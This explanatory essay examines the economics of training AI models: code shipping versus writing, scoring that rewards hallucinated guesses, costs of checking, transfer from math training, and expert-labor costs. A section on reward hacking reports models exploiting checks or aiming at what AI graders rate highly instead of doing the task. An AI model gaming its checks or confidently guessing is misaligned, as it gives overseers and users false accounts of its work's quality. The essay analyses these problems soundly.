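If AI-written code often has flaws that tests miss, some of the extra code should be held up before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone) raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on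 rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers calculated the totals. The 30% consists of 10% from autocomplete and 20% from agents that work alongside the programmer. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these can't release software. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is the figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

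The researchers attribute the remaining difference mainly to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, test the product and decide when it is ready, and writing code faster doesn't speed up any of that. These bottlenecks would exist even if the code were perfect, though poor code would make them worse by giving reviewers more to fix.

There are other possible explanations:

- A release may contain more changes than before, which a count of releases doesn't show.
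- The estimate for releases covers only developers who had already published some, and they may be more active than the rest. For agents that work alongside the programmer, commits rose by 217% among the least active developers but only 62% among the most active.
- Developers may be starting more projects that they never intend to release.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study is therefore consistent with the idea that tests leave out important qualities, but METR's maintainers provide much more direct evidence.

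### Why guessing pays

Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way tests are scored helps explain why hallucination persists. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average.

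Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but this might be less than it gave an answer rated fair that contained invented facts. The researchers use this scoring to explain why later training doesn't remove hallucinations, some of which start in pre-training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

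The group method of reinforcement learning shows how this could happen. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. Four times it says "I don't know", and four times it guesses, once correctly. With ordinary scoring, the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts gets −0.38. The advantages add up to +1.51 for the guesses and −1.51 for the "I don't know" answers, so training makes the model guess more, even though three of its four guesses were wrong.

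Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and subtracting points for errors accordingly. If the threshold is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this example, but its own formula gives 3.)

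| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, ordinary scoring | Expected score, errors cost 3 points | Better choice with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 | "I don't know" |

With this penalty, the eight attempts score 1, −3, −3, −3 and four zeros, for an average of −1. The lucky guess now has an advantage of +1.26, each wrong guess −1.26 and each "I don't know" +0.63, so training makes the model say "I don't know" more often.

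A penalty also makes mistakes in the answer key or the checking program more harmful. The rule-based program mentioned earlier rejected 10.4% of correct answers. If a model is 80% sure of a mathematics answer, that program would accept it only about 72% of the time. This lowers the expected score from +0.20 to −0.13, so the model would learn to say "I don't know" when it should answer. A developer who wants to penalise errors may first have to pay for a more accurate check.

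### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis had published the other three rates in late October.

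| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

All four are leading models, so the differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing without giving up general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Artificial Analysis had replaced some questions in the meantime. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. None of these results shows whether Google's models guess less because of how Google scored them in training.

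A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. The test's net score is more informative because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend for a confidence threshold of 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly, which means it gets about 12% wrong and leaves 9% unanswered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%. It guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but there are few of them.

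When the firm launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The score has risen by more than 60 points in a year, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. A public score that penalises errors may have encouraged the rise, but the models also know more.

### How common is reward hacking?

Recent reports differ on how often models exploit a check instead of doing the task. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) relays Google's statement that the model's cheating rate had fallen to 0%. A month later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warned users of GPT-6.2 Astra about reward hacking and described the model as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. His assessment is one commentator's judgment, based partly on other users'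 reactions, and includes no rate.

Barber and Denain's interviewees thought models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. These accounts could all be true, because the rate of reward hacking depends on the task and the check as well as the model. In the medical training described earlier, for example, a weak judge gave far more undeserved passes than a strong one. A developer also can't count cheating it doesn't detect, so a rate of 0% covers only the kinds it looked for.

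Better checks need a lot of expert time. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. That is 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every problem it kept. If a review took half an hour at $60 an hour, the reviews cost about $306 per problem kept. A later audit, which needed six or more engineers for each problem it examined, found that at least 82 of the 500 were still defective.

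Models can reduce the number of engineer reviews an audit needs. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers then reviewed each one. That took 1,430 reviews, compared with 3,655 for the full set. However, the engineers saw only the flagged tasks, so the audit may have missed faults in the others.

### Paying for a more complete check

A better test can close loopholes, but it still can't judge whether code is easy to maintain. The most complete check is to have an expert review every attempt. In the earlier example, that cost $3,200 for 320 attempts, while writing an automatic check cost $300. Experts are also less consistent than programs, as METR's maintainers showed when they rejected 32% of the changes their own projects had accepted. The inconsistency may matter less than the cost, because random scoring errors do less harm in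 training than errors a model can learn to exploit.

A model judge with a rubric costs much less than an expert and covers more than a test does, but it can make the same errors as the model being trained. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports a warning from the economist Christian Catalini and colleagues that using AI to check AI can create false confidence when both systems make the same assumptions. Adding a different kind of check can reduce this risk. In the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, three judges mark each document against a rubric, and the benchmark also compares the document with its sources. A document that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication gets no credit. As with grouped criteria, the drawback of this rule in training is that it removes partial credit.

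A developer could also run the automatic check on every attempt and pay an expert to review one in 20. In the example, that is 16 reviews per task, for a total of $160. The reviews would show whether the work was improving along with the test score and which faults the test kept missing, so an engineer could add checks for some of those faults. But 16 reviews are too few to reward good design in all 320 attempts, so the model would still learn mostly from the test.

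How much to spend on checking depends on what the qualities the tests leave out are worth. Passing the tests may be enough for a script that someone will use once, but a bank may have to maintain its payment software for decades. If the AI developer chooses the cheap check, the bank's programmers have to find and fix what it missed. The AI developer doesn't pay for their time, so it has little reason to buy a better check unless customers can see the difference and are willing to switch to another model.

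## Does training on mathematics and code improve other skills?

Training a model in one field can improve its work in another, which researchers call transfer. If training on mathematics and code improves a model's work in law or management, it matters less that developers buy so few tasks in those two fields. Experiments have found a lot of transfer between fields where a program can check the answer, and less from those fields to open-ended work. Some kinds of training on mathematics also make a model worse at other tasks.

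### What the two sides argue

Optimists point out that solving a long mathematics problem takes some of the same habits as a lawyer's or manager's work: breaking a problem into steps, noticing when a step has gone wrong and trying another way. Karpathy wrote in December 2025 that models trained on checkable problems develop such strategies spontaneously (quoted in Willison, 2025). On this view, a developer could teach these habits wherever checking is cheapest and expect them to help everywhere.

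Sceptics reply that developers don't behave as if this worked. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that developers pay to build environments for teaching models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make these purchases pointless, or they won't, in which case AI that can do nearly all knowledge work isn't close. He took the purchases as a sign that developers expect models to keep generalizing poorly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast a week earlier that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

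Patel describes a biologist whose job included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at a dinner with the biologist said it would be easy to train a model to do this. But another laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and the biologist does many other small tasks that vary from day to day. Building separate training for each of these tasks would cost more than it was worth, so a model would have to generalize to take over the job.

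The purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests, though. If transfer from mathematics gave a model half the skill it needs in finance, a developer competing for banks as customers would still pay for finance tasks to get the other half. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once on common tools instead of having every customer teach it, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge of a particular company.

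Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave another explanation in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Anthropic doesn't build environments to cover every skill, and compared the environments with pre-training text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices. On this view, developers buy tasks in many professions because the variety itself helps models learn skills that the tasks don't cover.

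Amodei still had a "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would learn to do them, because Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from easily verified tasks to others. If he was wrong, he expected the reason to be that many skills had transferred but not all. He runs Anthropic, whose value depends partly on whether he is right, and he gave no measurements.

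By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about how soon AI would overtake people, but not about transfer. In December 2025 he had thought it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build human-level AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was progress in mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

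Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still called GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" that couldn't work as his video editor. He now argued that AI research is itself easy to check, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models could therefore become very good at it without being good at much else, and then find better learning methods, which he expects to work in every field. His argument therefore no longer depends on skills carrying over from mathematics to video editing.

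### Gains in other checkable fields

The clearest experiment on mathematics alone comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had been through pre-training but not this kind of post-training, and trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer. The other learned to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written. The table gives percentage scores:

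| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

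Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points. It raised the medical score by less than three points, perhaps because the medical questions depend more on knowing facts. Some of the other gains are probably less impressive than they look, because a model that scores 10% on a fairly simple test may be failing to give its answer in the expected form, and almost any training can fix that.

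In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test using Guru, a collection of tasks from six fields. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 tasks from one field at a time, then tested them in all six. The models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will do without running it, unless they trained on those tasks directly.

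Models trained mainly on mathematics can fail almost completely at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Two such models with 7 billion weights, which other researchers had trained, scored 1.0% and 0.6%. Cheng and colleagues trained a model from the same starting point on the full Guru collection, which includes zebra puzzles, and it scored 39.4%. A program can check the answer to a zebra puzzle as easily as the answer to an equation, and solving one requires the kind of step-by-step reasoning that mathematics is supposed to teach.

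Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pre-training. Web text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so a model may already have most of the skill and need only a little more training to use it. It has seen far fewer zebra puzzles and has to learn how to solve them. Within mathematics and code, too, training in other fields raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

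A later experiment at the University of California, Riverside, supports this explanation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. Mathematics training raised the score on a set of short programming problems from 58.5% to 82.9%, and training on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model, raised it to 82.3%. Chat training also raised the mathematics score from 71.6% to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% reached with mathematics training. Because such different kinds of training had nearly the same effect, they probably brought out an ability that the model already had. Mistakes in reasoning fell from 27% of the mathematics problems to about 20%, so the gains didn't come only from tidier answers.

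Training on cheap tasks may not teach a model every skill. When a skill is common in pre-training text, a little practice in almost any field seems to improve it. A skill that is rare in that text, such as the unwritten part of a manager's job, may be like the zebra puzzles and benefit less from practice in other fields.

Mathematics seems to be a fairly good field to learn from. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training models in mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning, then calculating the minimum accuracy each could be expected to have in the other three fields. Nine of the 12 combinations improved on the original model. Training in mathematics helped in every other field, while no other kind of training helped much with database queries.

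### Similar tasks and shared habits

Transfer is also easier when the test resembles the training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), from the data vendor Surge AI, reports the largest recent experiment. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 expert-written programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. On the benchmark with the longest projects, which can take a model hours, it completed five of 20 projects, up from one.

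All six benchmarks test programming or other command-line work, and some use nearly the same format as the training tasks, so the results are little evidence about skills in law or teaching. The explanation for them may apply more widely, though. On one benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The model would miss one requirement, break something that used to work, or test only the cases its code already handled. It made these mistakes less often after training, and Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming.

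Surge has also tested transfer between two quite different fields. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 long office tasks and no software tasks. Its score on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers attribute the gain to habits that both kinds of work need, such as keeping track of the goal and checking the result.

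This result suggests that training on office tasks also improves coding. Office tasks may therefore be worth more than their effect on office work alone, and a developer who counts only that effect may buy too few of them. However, a companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), acknowledges that Surge did only one full training run. The gain on a second software benchmark was 2.8 points, which could easily be chance, and SWE-Bench Pro contains many faulty tasks. Surge also has an interest in showing that a few hundred office tasks improve skills broadly, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

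### Gains in work that needs judgment

Yin and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether training on checkable tasks improves a model's work on tasks that a program can't score. They trained models on mathematics, chat, and questions from the web with known answers, mostly in science and technology but some in business and history. They scored responses to the same prompts either by checking the final answer or with a reward model. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests. Before this training, the model scored 4.3%.

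| Training prompts | Reward from checking the answer | Reward from a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Chat | not possible | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics produced 45% as much improvement as training on chat. On Arena-Hard, a second test of open-ended requests, it produced 71% as much. This substantial transfer supports Amodei's claim that skills carry over from checkable tasks to others. But adding more checkable tasks didn't close the gap. Other researchers trained a model of the same size on 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many prompts, and it scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

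Another model judged the responses, so the chat-trained model may partly have learned to write responses that model judges score highly. A different judge gave lower scores but the same ranking, and the gap remained on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. Neither test resembles advising a legal client, and they resemble writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars even less.

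Partial transfer can also make direct training look like poor value. Training on 5,000 chat prompts raised the original model's AlpacaEval score by 57 points, but after the model had trained on mathematics, the same prompts raised its score by only 19 points, from 29.9% to 48.8%. A developer who starts with cheap tasks, as most do, may therefore see less benefit from each expensive task and buy fewer of them.

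### What models can lose

The largest losses come from imitation. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the model that copied another model's mathematics solutions fell from 69% to 42% at following instructions. Imitation had made it more likely to use words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for working through an equation but not for writing a resignation email, one of the tasks it was given. It scored 2.3% at spotting invented facts, far worse than guessing yes or no should give, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected form more than it had lost the ability to spot them.

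*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation. A model learned to disprove false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It improved on other mathematics tests only after the second stage.

But imitation isn't always harmful. *ROSS* (2026) describes retraining a 35-billion-weight model on selected parts of its own earlier attempts at mathematics. All the model's measured scores in code and instruction-following rose, and they rose more when it simply imitated its own successful attempts. The damage in the earlier study may therefore have come from copying a different model, which forces a larger change in how the model writes. Demonstrations by human experts could carry the same risk, since they are also someone else's writing.

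Reinforcement learning can also weaken other skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on harder mathematics problems instead of the full range, its score on a difficult competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on short programming problems was nine points lower, at 73.1%. Data buyers want tasks that models usually fail, so buying the tasks that best train one skill could weaken others in the same way. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training after chat training reduced the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

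Developers can avoid much of this by mixing fields. In the Guru experiments, a model trained on all six fields together did about as well in each field as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. When Yin and colleagues followed chat training with the varied web questions instead of mathematics, the AlpacaEval score fell by less than one point.

A subtler loss is variety, since a model's attempts become more alike as reinforcement learning favours those that succeed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in their 7-billion-weight model. The trained model beat the original on competition mathematics when each had a few attempts per problem, but the original caught up when each had 64, because its attempts covered more approaches. Making the trained model choose its words more randomly restored some variety. A similar narrowing would be a drawback in brainstorming or fiction, where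 people want varied ideas, but these measurements cover only problems with right answers.

### Do small experiments apply to the largest models?

The main patterns have held across the model sizes researchers have tried. Cheng and colleagues got very similar results from models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Yin and colleagues from models with 4 and 8 billion. The narrowing may shrink as models get larger, since the larger Guru model stayed ahead of the model it was trained from on competition mathematics, however many attempts each had.

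But most of these experiments used Alibaba's Qwen models, which are unusually easy to improve. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which random or even wrong rewards produced significant gains, often in Qwen models and much less in others. Some of the apparent transfer from mathematics could therefore be peculiar to Qwen models.

The models also differ in how much training they have already had. A raw model that has never practised answering questions can improve a lot with little training, and Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain in mathematics and code. The leading companies' models made those easy gains long ago. The 35-billion-weight model in *ROSS* had already been through reinforcement learning, and retraining it on code changed its scores on three mathematics competitions by −1.8, +1.6 and +2.7 points. One more batch of coding tasks probably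 changes a leading model's other skills by amounts closer to these than to the 24-point gains in small models.

The leading companies, however, train on far more tasks and fields than any of these experiments used. If Amodei is right that transfer depends on variety, small experiments with one field at a time will underestimate transfer. A company could test this by leaving one profession's tasks out of a large training run and measuring how well the model did them. It would have a commercial reason to keep the result secret, because competitors could learn from it which expert tasks they could stop buying.

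## Is the price of expert hours the reason some skills lag?

High pay is probably not the reason some skills get little training. An hour of a well-paid expert's time costs the developer more, but the work is also worth more to customers, and the two roughly cancel. There is no similar offset when a skill needs more expert hours or its work costs more to check. However, other causes, such as demand for coding tools, could produce much the same pattern of lagging skills.

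### Three meanings of "price"

When people say that a skill is too expensive to teach, they may mean that experts charge a lot per hour, that the skill takes many hours to teach, or that the work is costly to check. A skill can be expensive in one of these ways and cheap in another. In the earlier example, the accountant charged three times as much per hour as the teacher but cost less in total, because a program could compare every attempt with one correct tax return.

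A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how the three interact. Employers pay a wage $w$ for $L$ hours of some kind of work each year, and the developer hopes to earn a share $f$ of that wage bill. To train the model, it buys $H$ hours of experts' writing time at a rate $p$. An overhead factor $k$ covers review, rejected tasks and the vendor's share, and $C$ is the cost of computing. The developer's return is the value of the skill divided by the cost of teaching it:

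$$\text{return} = \frac{f w L}{k p H + C}$$

In the earlier example, the legal task cost $2,510 and its author earned $560, so $k$ was about 4.5. It was lower for the programming task, about 2.9, mainly because software tests did most of the checking.

If contractors earn the usual wage for their profession, $p$ equals $w$, and dividing the top and bottom by $w$ gives

$$\text{return} = \frac{f L}{k H + C/w}$$

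When computing is cheap, $C/w$ is close to zero and the return is about $fL/(kH)$, which doesn't contain the wage. Higher pay raises the return when computing is expensive, because it makes $C/w$ smaller. If computing is half the total cost, for instance, 10% higher pay raises the return by nearly 5%.

### Payroll clerks and managers

In a hypothetical example, payroll clerks earn $25 an hour and operations managers earn $100. Each group works 500 million hours a year, the equivalent of about 250,000 full-time jobs, and the developer earns 1% of each group's total wages. The clerks' skill is therefore worth $125 million a year to the developer, and the managers' is worth $500 million. The developer buys 25,000 tasks for each skill.

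| Assumptions | Cost, clerks | Return, clerks | Cost, managers | Return, managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours to write each task, overhead factor of 3, no computing | $7.5 million | 16.7 | $30 million | 16.7 |
| The same, plus $2,400 of computing per task | $67.5 million | 1.9 | $90 million | 5.6 |
| Managers' tasks take 20 hours each, with an overhead factor of 4.5; no computing | $7.5 million | 16.7 | $225 million | 2.2 |
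| The same, plus $2,400 of computing per task | $67.5 million | 1.9 | $285 million | 1.8 |

In the first row, the managers' higher pay makes no difference to the return, and in the second it raises their return. In the third, the managers' return is 7.5 times lower than the clerks'. Longer tasks account for a factor of 5 and extra overhead for a factor of 1.5. Adding the cost of computing to both almost removes the gap. The $2,400 is Mechanize's estimate and may be much too high for typical tasks, so the third row could be closer to the truth for many skills.

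The hourly rate still matters if it differs from the usual wage. After layoffs in a profession, people may accept half their former pay, which makes their skill cheaper to teach to a model without making it less valuable. An executive with a demanding job might want double the usual rate to give up an evening, and paying that rate halves the return if computing is cheap.

A developer with enough money should also train on any skill with a return above 1. In the last row, the managers' skill has the lower return but brings in $215 million more than it costs, while the clerks' skill brings in about $58 million more. So cost can explain why such a developer ignores a valuable skill only if the return is below 1 or something other than money is scarce, such as people who can check the quality of tasks. A developer that can supervise only a limited number of expert hours should use them where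 each hour adds the most value, which favours well-paid work.

### Where the wage cancels in a published model

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, work out a more detailed version of this calculation for computer vision. A company decides how much of a visual task, such as inspecting parts, to give to an AI system. The researchers assume that labelling an image costs eight times what a worker in that occupation earns while making the judgment, because eight people judge each image. An inspector who earns $60,000 a year and spends a fifth of their working time making 12,000 visual judgments earns $1 for each, so a labelled image costs $8. Doubling inspectors' pay doubles both the cost of the labels and the savings from automation.

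The engineering cost doesn't depend on the inspectors' pay. Li and colleagues estimate that the system costs about $2.1 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain, or roughly $3.5 million over five years. Leaving out interest and other costs, the company needs to save about $700,000 a year to break even. If each worker spends a tenth of their time on the task, the company would need 140 workers who earn $50,000 or 47 who earn $150,000 to save that much. High pay therefore makes automation more attractive, as in the calculation with expensive computing.

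Li and colleagues find that if each company builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay for visual work. The figure rises to 99.6% if one system serves the whole economy, because the users share the fixed cost. An AI developer that sells one model to everyone is closer to the second case. But these figures are for sorting images into categories, and setting a realistic legal task is much less standardised than labelling a photograph.

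The study also shows why $H$ varies. On a task with two categories, a small system replaces 80% of the labour, and a medium-sized one with four times as much data replaces 91%. With 500 categories, the figures are 35% and 75%. Each further improvement costs more than the last, so a single company often does best to automate the easy part and leave the rest to people. A developer might likewise buy enough legal tasks to make a model a useful assistant, but not the many more it would need to replace a lawyer. If one system served the whole economy, however, full automation would be the cheapest choice for work that accounts for 95.8% of the pay.

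### Selling the knowledge that replaces you

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a theory that puts more weight on checking. The cost of automating a task falls as computing and recorded knowledge accumulate, and companies automate the task when this cost drops below the wage. Well-paid work should therefore reach that point sooner than equally complex work that pays less. But a person still has to be able to check the result, at a cost of

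$$\text{cost of checking} = \text{expert's wage} \times \frac{\text{delay before the outcome is known}}{\text{expert's experience}}$$

The delay before the outcome of work is known can be milliseconds, for an error that a compiler catches, or years, for an investment in a start-up. This delay counts as a cost even if the expert spends little time on the work, because the expert remains responsible until then. Experience helps an expert judge sooner, but very experienced people may charge so much that their checking is no cheaper.

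In this formula, high pay seems to be an obstacle, but a company should be willing to spend more on checking valuable work. If its checking budget rises in proportion to the wage, the wage cancels out again and the delay becomes the deciding factor. This goes beyond the paper, which mostly treats the budget as given. The formula describes checking by companies that use AI, but developers face the same problem in training when outcomes are slow.

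Catalini and colleagues also explain why experts sell knowledge that may replace them. When an expert corrects a model or scores its answer, the correction or score can become training data that makes similar work cheaper to automate. Experts as a group might do better to refuse this work, but one expert's refusal achieves little if another with the same knowledge accepts. They call this the "Codifier's Curse" and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

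This could help keep $p$ near the current wage. Experts who could bargain together might ask for compensation for the income their profession would lose, and the hourly rate could then become a real obstacle. The theory includes no estimates of the size of these effects.

### Data that nobody has to buy

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers an explanation in which developers don't buy expert hours. People produce data as a by-product of their work, and data from one task can help automate similar ones. Fields that start with a lot of data are automated early, produce more and generate still more data. Other fields are automated only once enough useful data reaches them.

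Programming fits this account well. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. Office work may be starting to fit it too. Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents, according to a Reuters report cited in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026).

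Whether the early leaders stay ahead depends partly on how easily one kind of work can replace another. If automated work easily replaces other work, the economy uses more of it and the lead can grow. But if a company needs both kinds, such as software and good management, the lagging work becomes a bottleneck and draws more investment and data. Farboodi and colleagues find that automation eventually reaches every field if chains of similar tasks let data spread between all of them, though the last part takes a long time. Developers' large purchases of expert work suggest that by-product data isn't yet enough for many skills.

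### What else could favour software?

Cheap hours and easy checking don't seem to be enough to make a skill one of the first that developers teach. Clerical work has both, yet the published training mixes contain far more code than office work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a language model score how well almost 18,000 job tasks from O\*NET suit reinforcement learning. The score averages eight features, such as how easily a program can simulate the setting, and physical tasks get zero. Computing and mathematics occupations average 56 out of 100, and office administration averages 53.

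Across all occupations, the researchers found no significant relationship between pay and suitability, so well-paid jobs aren't generally harder to train for. They note that low pay can weaken the business case for automation. Copies of office software also cost more to build than most programming environments. Both factors may partly explain why clerical work came later, but there are several other possible explanations.

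**Demand.** Coding is a huge market, and Barber and Denain report that training on code has already proved worthwhile. In the return calculation, strong demand means a large $f$. Low cost isn't enough by itself. One founder told them that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less. Demand is hard to separate from ease of checking. Catalini and colleagues observe that people first adopted AI widely for work they could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Easy checking therefore lowers the cost of training and makes customers more willing to use the result.

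A model that has read a lot of code needs fewer expert hours ($H$) to become good at coding. This fits the experiments on transfer, in which a little practice in almost any field improved skills that were common in pre-training text. Existing text explains the small number of legal tasks less well, because statutes and court decisions are plentiful too. A small number of tasks may even mean the model already does the work well enough.

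AI companies employ many programmers and researchers who can write tasks and recognise a bad answer. Using in-house staff would avoid the vendor's share, which would reduce the overhead factor for the earlier legal task from 4.5 to 2.9. That saving is useful but much too small to explain the imbalance in the published mixes. Staff expertise could matter more by affecting which weaknesses the staff notice. But AI companies also employ managers, so in-house expertise explains a lack of medical tasks better than a lack of management tasks.

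Because of liability, a hospital may need a doctor to approve everything a model recommends, which limits what it will pay for the model. Privacy also makes patient records and clients' letters hard to use in training. But developers and researchers have built many medical tests and rubrics despite these obstacles, which may limit the use of AI in hospitals and law firms more than they limit its training.

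**Automating AI research.** AI developers also use their own models. If better coding speeds up a company's research, the skill can be worth much more to it than the $fwL$ it earns from customers. The company might then reasonably pay $20,000 for an unusually complex software task, even if few customers need that ability. For the same reason, it would also favour machine-learning experiments, which its own staff can design and a program can often score.

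### Management as a test case

Management is a good test because managers earn a lot, use computers for most of their work and appear in very few benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues name it as one of the most economically valuable fields that benchmarks neglect. They think researchers chose other fields mainly because the instructions were easy to write and the results easy to verify. However, an academic who designs a benchmark doesn't earn a share of managers' wages, so these choices are weak evidence of what a profit-seeking developer would do.

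If the return calculation is roughly right, high pay can't explain the neglect, but the hours and checking required could. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's training-suitability scores are lowest for executives, at 34, compared with 37 for entry-level workers and a high of 43 for mid-level workers. Chief executives rank high on an older measure of how much language models could help with their work, but low on suitability for training because success is often subjective and the situations are hard to simulate.

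A serious obstacle can have little effect on an average, so the difference between 34 and 43 may matter more than its size suggests. A task that scored 1 out of 10 for checking and 10 for each of the other seven features would get 87.5 out of 100, even though those seven features don't help much if nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

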